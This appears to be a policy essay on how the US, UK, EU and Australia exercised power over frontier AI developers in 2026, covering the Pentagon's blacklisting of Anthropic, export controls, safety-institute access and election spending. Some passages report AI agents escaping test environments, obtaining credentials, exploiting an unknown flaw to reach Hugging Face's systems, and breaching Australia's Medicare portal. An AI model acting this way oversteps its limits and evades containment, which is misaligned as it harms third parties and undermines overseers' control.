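| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The department responded to the refusal of an essential contract term |

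The judges disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. An uncooperative American supplier fits the term "any person" much more easily than "adversary". But the judges also drew different conclusions from similar events. Lin has the better argument about motive. Michael's memorandum linked the growing risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before his officials had made the findings the law required.

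The majority's concern about training is reasonable, because a model trained to refuse some requests may refuse one at a bad moment. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down during military operations. But the department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before using it, without Anthropic's supervision. Every leading developer also trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could justify excluding any of them.

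Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had described the designation as an overreach, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer told the judges that a department unhappy with Claude could simply stop buying it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice the law required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower kind of threat. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit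 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would take the case. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

So far, neither side has won outright. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it did not get Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic kept its two limits on Claude's use but lost the Pentagon as a customer.

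Anthropic could afford this partly because $200 million over two years is a small sum for a leading developer. The boycott by contractors was much more dangerous, since the company expected it to eliminate between half and all of its revenue from them and to cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Lin's ruling removed that threat. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the offering was a record.

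### Who took over the work

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". Google and xAI were also available. The Pentagon had signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025, with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, and similar agreements with Google and xAI in July. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. It is less clear which of these companies took over each of Claude's tasks.

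Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. The health department had already decided to switch Claude off when it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives," which suggests nobody had checked these beforehand. One contractor moved a project for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

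It was harder to stop using Claude where engineers had built it into other systems. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove it, and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons told teams to pause work that used it. Trade associations told Lin that their members were having to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Nobody knows the full cost of the withdrawal, because Lin's injunction of 26 March halted it outside the Pentagon after a month.

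The government then began to return to Anthropic. On 7 April, the company announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding flaws in software. According to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA and NASA were deploying it around mid-April, although the NSA is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a risk. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together, seven weeks after Trump had written, "We don't need it, we don't want it". Lin's injunction allowed agencies to use Anthropic's models but did not require them to. Officials seem to have found Anthropic hard to replace, at least for cybersecurity.

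### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used more conventional means to pressure developers. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

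The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be deceiving its customers, so the FTC could hold a developer to its public claims even where no AI law applies. It generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct. Breaking such an order is expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over an order from 2012.

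The inquiry includes the company that replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon, so it does not look like another punishment for Anthropic's opinions. It also counts in the government's favour on the knowledge test, because access does not depend on the developer's goodwill. The commission can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, though the company can ask the court to narrow it. It is too early to say whether the commission will get more than documents and testimony.

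### The request about cryptography

The government's dealings with developers over cryptography have been much more secretive. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the government's AI testing centre since the summer that their models were improving unexpectedly fast at mathematics that could help break encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages. The administration asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal it.

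*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a similar account from the New York Times, in which the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

The government's public warnings on 2 December were rather confusing. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but a joint notice from the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) sets the notices side by side.

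OpenAI and Anthropic followed on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had each found weaknesses, reported them promptly and consulted officials on "what to disclose and when". They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026).

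The evidence for the request therefore consists of anonymous accounts. The agency disputes them, and the companies' statement does not mention them. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. If the NSA did ask, it got secrecy and perhaps some delay. The companies got a say in the timing of the announcement and publicly argued for continuing the research.

Cryptography researchers were being urged to defer to the NSA as early as 1981, when a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that they voluntarily show the agency their papers before publishing them. In 2026, private companies were telling the agency about weaknesses in codes, even though it employs some of the world's best codebreakers. It may already have known about some of these weaknesses, but it still needed the companies to tell it what their unreleased models could do.

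### Punishing one developer and losing them all

Hegseth was right when he told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and his threat depended on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best available model is worth 100 to the Pentagon, the second best 95, and the best it could manage without any frontier developer 40. The Pentagon would lose 5 by expelling the leading developer, which an official might accept to make an example of it. It would lose 60 if it lost all the developers. This is why a government can bully each developer in turn and still be unable to do without the group.

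The government loses more by expelling a developer that has pulled ahead. If the best model were worth 100 and the second-best only 70, the government would lose 30 by expelling the leading developer, and officials would look for a way to reconcile. The government's return to Anthropic after the release of Mythos fits this pattern.

Competition among developers strengthens the government as a buyer but weakens it when it wants a pause in research. The NSA can learn from a single developer that a code is weak. But to keep that knowledge from spreading, it needs every developer capable of finding the weakness to hold back, including any abroad, so having a rival supplier doesn't help.

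Developers could use their collective power over the Pentagon only by refusing together. But each would like the contracts that another gives up, and antitrust law may also discourage joint action. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the District of Columbia raised their fees. A refusal on principle might fare better than that boycott, which was about pay, but few company lawyers would recommend taking the risk.

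Employees of OpenAI and Google showed more solidarity with Anthropic than their employers did. Staff of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, in their personal capacities. But an objection in court does not deprive the Pentagon of a model, and OpenAI went ahead with its Pentagon agreement. Industry bodies also objected to the precedent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association of computer and communications companies, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what could get them excluded.

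### Could the government build its own?

The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it could afford a frontier model. Its national laboratories also employ excellent computer scientists, but the laboratories' machines are small by the industry's standards. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore that simulates nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 main processors. By mid-2025, xAI's data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 AI chips, and developers have built much larger sites since.

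Finding staff would be a bigger problem than getting chips. According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models, but training a model takes different skills. Most people who have them work for developers, which pay more than the civil service can.

If the US government started a crash programme to replace AI developers, it would probably end up hiring them. The Manhattan Project built an atomic industry from very little in about three years, but the government hired companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide to build and run the plants. Trump's Genesis Mission, a national programme for using AI in science that began in November 2025, took the same approach. Within a month, the Energy Department had signed agreements with two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

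The government could also keep using models it already has. A copy of Claude on the Pentagon's computers keeps working if Anthropic objects, because the company has no access to it. But to update the copy, engineers have to replace it with a new model, which only a developer can train. Officials could instead use models that anyone can download, but the strongest of these come from Chinese companies, which the Pentagon is unlikely to trust with secret work.

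By the exit test, the government can do without any single developer for most tasks, but it depends on the industry as a whole wherever it needs the most capable models. Nothing it did in 2026 reduced that dependence.

### Does business now take orders from the state?

Wolin thought the Nazis had subordinated business to the state and that America had reversed the roles. Much of what happened in 2026 looks closer to the Nazi pattern. The president threatened a company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help while the government stopped using it. His defence secretary talked of compelling it to work, and in June his commerce department made it withdraw two models. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several other models without telling the public. The companies mostly complied, and the appeals court's reasoning leaves each of them open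 to exclusion from military work.

Anthropic's resistance is the main evidence on the other side. In 1933, Nazi officials forced the aircraft manufacturer Hugo Junkers to give up his patents and control of his companies by threatening to charge him with treason. Anthropic, by contrast, sued the government, won an order against the president's ban, and still refuses to supply Claude for mass surveillance. The government's commands to Anthropic also came from particular officials, while other parts of the government were asking for the company's help.

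Wolin may have drawn the contrast too sharply. Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner found in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (2006) that the regime usually relied on contracts and incentives, and that firms could often turn down work. If businesses kept some freedom even under the Nazis, a few successful refusals do not prove that American developers are in charge.

### Or do the state and the firms both gain?

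A follower of Wolin could treat these disputes as quarrels between partners and ask what the military and the companies could do afterwards that they could not before. The Pentagon wanted AI without a supplier's conditions. OpenAI and other developers were ready to provide more of it and gained business, while Anthropic regained some through Mythos. Wolin thought Superpower, the military and security side of the state, would grow this way, with private technology extending its reach and few outsiders able to check it.

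The cryptography episode fits this account better than the Pentagon dispute does. Two companies and a few officials know which codes are weak, and they decided together what everyone else would learn. There are good reasons not to publish a method of breaking codes, but the NSA's decisions about unreleased models are also secret. VandeHei compares this arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it as proactive. The White House promoted the companies' statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called their cooperation with the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security".

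The Pentagon litigation is harder to reconcile with the idea that the partners escape control. Lin made the government produce its records, and anyone can now read Michael's emails and the thin memorandum behind the designation. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Wolin had expected judges to defer to the government's national security claims, as the appeals majority largely did. But Lin protected a company's right to speak, and was not asked to decide whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. Officials and their suppliers can still settle that question in a contract.

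Wolin's theory may become impossible to refute if both conflict and cooperation count as partnership. But the command and partnership accounts do make different predictions. If the state commands the firms, a company that resists should eventually drop its conditions, whereas if they are partners, it should return to government work with at least some of its conditions intact. Anthropic's return to government work through Mythos supports partnership, while the Pentagon's continued exclusion of Claude supports command. A better test would be for two or three leading developers to insist on the same limit at once, because Hegseth could not then respond by pointing to other vendors.

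## What can governments without a leading developer do?

When the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, it could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI, which are also American companies. Most governments have no leading developer at home. They use models from foreign firms, so they can lose access if the firm decides to withhold a model or its government orders it to.

Wolin described a partnership between corporations and the state within one country, in which each gained power from the other while citizens lost it. He did not write about countries without a leading developer. Parts of his argument still apply to them, since a British official can know as little about a model as an American official does. But he expected the partnership to strengthen the state, and it is hard to see how Anthropic's growing power would strengthen the British state.

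For governments outside the United States and China, events after January 2026 made the divide between countries over AI look at least as important as the one between public and private power. *Silicon Sovereigns* had suggested that month that the public-private divide may be the most important, noting that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked.

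### Britain's testers

Britain prepared for its dependence better than most countries. The government set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. The institute lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In three years, ministers built the kind of skill that Wolin expected governments to lose, which is good evidence that a state can reverse that loss if it wants to.

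Despite its skill, the institute can test leading developers' models before release only because they allow it voluntarily; no British law compels them to. Developers also benefit from the testing. Before launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic worked with the institute, the US government and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. The company cited those tests when it defended the model a few days later.

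Britain used to have a leading developer. DeepMind was an independent London company until Google bought it in 2014. It still has its headquarters there, but its models belong to its American parent. Parliament did not give ministers a broad power to block takeovers of AI companies on security grounds until 2021.

### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. That day, it also gave a few invited organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. Three days later, the company received the Commerce Department directive that led it to withdraw both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban on access by foreign nationals applied both inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

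The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter using two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). His department can impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it can require a licence where a product might reach foreign military intelligence. Lutnick feared that China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models for military intelligence, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the letter covered every foreigner in every country, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these powers so broadly.

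The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely does not count as an export. A bill before Congress would let the department regulate remote access, which implies that its supporters thought the department lacked that power. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

Access came back in stages, and Americans came first:

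| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | Invited organisations |
| 12 June | Lutnick's first letter | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" | Nobody | A set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls | The public, from 1 July | A set of US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

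The 26 June exemption also covered foreign employees of the trusted partners and of Anthropic. A British engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again while the British government could not.

*Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the directive lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, and that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance". The refusal had a practical excuse, since a company that cannot tell American users from foreign ones cannot identify British users either. But that excuse would not apply to a short list of government offices, and the department approved a similar list of American organisations two weeks later.

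The threat that justified all this may have been small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives test results to support the company's earlier claim that other models could do the same. Several weaker models found the flaws that Amazon's researchers had reported, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. A company under an export ban has a strong incentive to publish such a result. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

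*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, to get the controls lifted, Anthropic promised the US government it would look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on arrangements for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short, according to the same report. Anthropic also offered American evaluators earlier access, help from its technical staff and a share of its computing power. It made no matching offer to the allied governments whose citizens had lost access to the model.

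### Britain loses its early access and gets it back

By July, the US administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In September, a government was also left without access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic's announcement said the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

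Politico reported the likely reason on 24 September. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quotes a senior administration official who explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies" and said the White House had treated every new frontier model this way. The official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

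That aim is reasonable. If a model can find serious flaws in software that American hospitals and power companies use, the US government will want a head start on fixing them. But British hospitals often use the same software, and British testers might find flaws the Americans missed. Letting both governments test at once would have protected more people, unless American officials thought British ones would leak, which the official did not suggest.

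On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give Britain early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment when Reuters asked them, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI's testing of Mythos 5.2 before its release in November supports the report. Nobody has publicly explained the change. British lobbying may have worked, or the Americans may have wanted the institute's help, since it is better funded than their own centre.

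Britain regained access within about five weeks, so the practical damage was probably slight. But the episode shows that a government without a leading developer fails the knowledge test for unreleased models. UK AISI had the money, the staff and a good record with Anthropic, yet it lost access to a model because of a request from officials in Washington, who didn't need a law to back it.

### Building a model or borrowing one

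Governments that dislike this position often talk about "sovereign AI", meaning models that no foreign company or state can switch off. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, the University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) ask how much of that is feasible. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power that developers use to build and run frontier models. The cost of staying at the frontier also multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so a government that matched the leaders once would have to spend 8 to 43 times as much to match them again three years later.

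Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that few states can train models at that pace, but that many could control how and where models run. The Pentagon, for example, holds copies of Claude that Anthropic cannot switch off. An ally could ask for its own copies, but it would need the US government's consent, because giving another country a trained model looks much more like an ordinary export than letting its citizens use a website does. A negotiated guarantee of access has the same weakness, because it depends on the government that said "zero chance" keeping its word.

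Models that anyone can download avoid this problem, and the best of them are Chinese. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. In a separate test on 41 recent flaws in browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models did so about 20 times.

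The gap has narrowed since then. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33, even though the company had removed cyberattack material from its training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A government that runs such a model on its own computers cannot suddenly lose access to it, but it still relies on a foreign firm for the next version, and Moonshot answers to the Chinese state. That risk may be acceptable for office work or routine checks of the government's own software, but a defence ministry will probably not accept it.

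### The European Commission's new powers

The European Union has no leading developer either, though Mistral in France builds capable models. But since 2 August 2026, EU law has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

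Under the AI Act, the Commission usually begins by asking a provider for documents, and it can fine the provider for incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to examine it. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. On paper, the Commission can therefore examine a model even if its developer objects, which neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart has the right to do.

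The Commission may soon have to use it. According to a Bloomberg report of 4 December, relayed by Reuters, the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In the best-known case, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, OpenAI was running several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had gone rogue, because the models were looking for ways through a computer system, as OpenAI had instructed, and people at OpenAI had failed to contain them.

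By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption leaves it no authority over the matter, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so if the hacks happened during such testing, the Commission's new powers did not yet apply.

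The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. No developer intended its agent to escape and break into another company's servers, so the act, read literally, may be stricter about a careful field trial than a careless accident. The Commission has a better argument if the agents ran on models that the companies were already selling in Europe, because providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks for as long as they offer them. Developers exempt from the AI Act must also still obey ordinary laws against computer intrusion.

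The dispute matters beyond these two cases because developers now do some of their riskiest work with models they have not released. An authority that can act only after release cannot address those risks when they arise. If the lawyers are right, the EU would have to amend the act to cover that work.

### Can a large market replace a developer?

The Commission's power over American companies comes from some 450 million potential customers. Italy has used the same kind of power successfully on its own, without a developer comparable to OpenAI. In March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Because OpenAI wanted Italian users, it brought ChatGPT back about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check.

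This works when the company makes the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $10 billion a year in the EU and would have to spend $500 million to satisfy the Commission. It will probably pay. But if the US government forbids the company to sell to foreigners, the $10 billion no longer gives Europe leverage, because the developer can't choose to earn it. The Commission's strongest sanction is to remove a model from the market, which doesn't help a government that has already lost access to the model. Nothing in the AI Act could have restored access to Fable 5. Sobhan reports that in June some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed to secure its own AI.

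A large market gives governments the least leverage over the most dangerous models. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission had no European release to regulate, even though anyone who stole the model could have used it against European networks. When a developer withholds its riskiest model from the European market, European evaluators don't get access to it either.

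Washington can also retaliate against enforcement. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, Trump threatened to open a trade investigation. The threat of retaliation had not stopped the Commission from issuing the fine, so it is not always a deterrent. Still, a European official considering a fine for Anthropic or OpenAI has to think about US tariffs on cars. Wolin would see a government's defense of its companies abroad as strong evidence of symbiosis between the two at home.

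The EU's large market therefore gives it real influence over how companies behave in Europe, but almost none over whether they may sell there. Smaller countries have less influence over companies' behaviour. For example, a developer that could do without Australian customers has less reason to accept strict Australian rules.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

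The three-month gap could reflect a failure of honesty, if OpenAI knew what its agent had done and kept quiet, or a failure of monitoring, if it took months to notice. To find out which, Australian investigators would need OpenAI's internal logs, which belong to a company on another continent.

Since 2018, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law have had to report serious data breaches, but the duty falls on whoever held the data. Legislators assumed that the intruder would be a criminal, who would not report the breach. In this case the intruder belonged to a large company, which could have told the Australian government as soon as it knew. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but that duty depends on the developer noticing the incident and being honest about it.

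Some of Australia's dependence was avoidable. Woodward and Rogoyski note that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems without owning a frontier model, and that most successful intrusions still exploit basic weaknesses. An agency that watched its own portal closely might have spotted the intruder in June, but it would have struggled to work out that the intruder was an OpenAI agent, or whether the same agent had visited other systems. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, so the Australian case was one of a series that only OpenAI could see in full.

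American officials have since moved to get such reports themselves. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. If developers comply, the US government may learn of the next breach of an Australian database before the Australian government does.

### The five tests in Britain and the EU

| Test | Britain | European Union |
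|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Expert staff, but no right to see an unreleased model | A legal right to documents and models, which may not reach research before release |
| Veto | No specific power to block a model | Power to restrict or withdraw a model, with no known use so far |
| Authorship | No binding law on frontier models | Binding duties that survived industry opposition |
| Exit | Can replace one American developer with another, but not all of them | Much the same, with Mistral as a partial substitute |
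| Public control | Voters can change British policy but not American export decisions | Parliament and the courts can change the rules, but not American export decisions |

Britain has the better testers and the EU has the better law, so each would improve its position by copying the other. Britain could do so fairly cheaply, since it already has the staff a statute would need. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September. A British law could require developers to submit any model they sell in Britain, but it could not have overridden the White House's request about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling there.

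On authorship, the EU's result counts against Wolin even though the companies are foreign. It may be easier to write strict rules for another country's industry. Lindblom thought governments defer to companies because they need the companies' investment, and most of the jobs and data centres that frontier developers create are in the United States. France and Germany, which had Mistral and Aleph Alpha to protect, tried to exempt general-purpose models from binding rules in 2023. If Europe gets the leading developer its politicians want, its rules may well become weaker.

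### Symbiosis or one-sided dependence?

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade between unequal partners turns into political power. In 1938, more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but Bulgaria accounted for only one or two per cent of Germany's. Both countries gained from the trade, but ending it would have ruined Bulgaria and barely affected Germany, so Bulgaria had to stay on good terms with Germany.

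Britain's position resembles Bulgaria's in this respect. Both sides benefit when UK AISI gives Anthropic free expert testing in return for early access. But when the arrangement lapsed in September, Anthropic released its model on schedule, while British officials lost their only early view of it. The relationship is therefore closer to one-sided dependence than to symbiosis. The same is true of Australia, which gave OpenAI nothing the company would have missed and had to wait for OpenAI's account of a break-in at Australia's own health insurer.

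The EU is harder to classify. Developers have changed their conduct to keep European customers, so the dependence is mutual, though Europe would find it harder to do without the models than the companies would to do without Europe. But the EU does not gain what Wolin thought the state gained from symbiosis. The American military and security services get surveillance and cyber abilities from their developers that they can deny to others, while the Commission gets the power to fine a company for what it does with a model, provided the company is still allowed to sell it in Europe.

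## Do citizens have a say over frontier AI?

The public control test is whether citizens can change the arrangement between a government and its AI developers against the wishes of both. The United States is a fairer place to apply it than Britain, because American voters can remove the American officials who decide which models reach Britain, and British voters cannot. Americans tried hard to change the arrangement in 2026, although Wolin had expected them to stop trying because he thought citizens were coming to feel politically powerless. They had far more effect on where companies could build data centres than on the models themselves.

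### What an independent regulator leaves unsettled

Accounts of regulatory capture leave out demobilisation, which is half of Wolin's thesis. In Stigler's account, consumers are also passive, but only because each loses too little from a bad rule to bother organising. He did not suggest that the system makes them more passive over time. If capture were the whole problem, a regulator that industry could not influence would solve it.

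A regulator could pass the tests of knowledge and veto and still fail the test of public control. Suppose Congress created one with a thousand excellent testers who may never work for a developer, and gave it the power to examine any model and block any release. Its board members would serve for life, publish no reasons and decide for themselves how much risk the country should accept. If they approved a model that most of the public wanted stopped, voters could not replace them, and the courts could not overrule them because the law would give the courts no standard to apply.

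Most independent agencies have limited freedom. A legislature sets their purpose in law and can change it. The agencies have to explain their decisions, and courts review the explanations. These checks are largely separate from rules that keep industry out, so a government could make its AI testers independent of developers and still leave citizens without a say.

### What Americans told pollsters

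Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast" and 8 per cent "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54 per cent of Republicans also thought the pace too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control.

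In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Respondents give up nothing by supporting a safety standard in a poll, so the 86 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many would accept slower or more expensive products in return.

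Surveys after the November midterm elections gave very different estimates of how much AI had mattered. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI drove one per cent of votes and was "literally the bottom option". The results are probably compatible. Buchanan's wording suggests that his respondents picked from a list. Someone who picked the cost of living could still have told NBC that data centres were a major factor, since many people blame them for higher electricity bills.

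To act on the view that AI is moving too fast, a voter needs a candidate who agrees, a Congress that will pass a law, and an official who can apply that law to a particular model. Many Americans doubt they will get even the first two. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party on AI, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans.

Wolin would have recognised that distrust. He would also have recognised the mood that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, described at an event Mills reported on. Mamo said voters were angry less about any one use of AI than about a world that felt "less and less in their control". But Wolin expected such people to give up, and these voters still cared enough to be angry.

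### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

AI companies, their investors and their opponents spent money on the midterms mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, using a different tracker, gives $72.3 million. Either figure is about 2 per cent of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on all House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The total in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) is much larger and includes the cryptocurrency industry. These figures measure spending by groups with an interest in AI policy, not what campaigns in general spent on adverts made with AI tools.

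| Group | Main donors | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, $25 million | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Lost a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won one in Florida and a number of safe seats |
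| Public First | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers; the company gave $40 million to a linked non-profit | Stronger safeguards | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | Stronger rules, and making AI money a liability for candidates | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | Much the same | All six of its targets lost |

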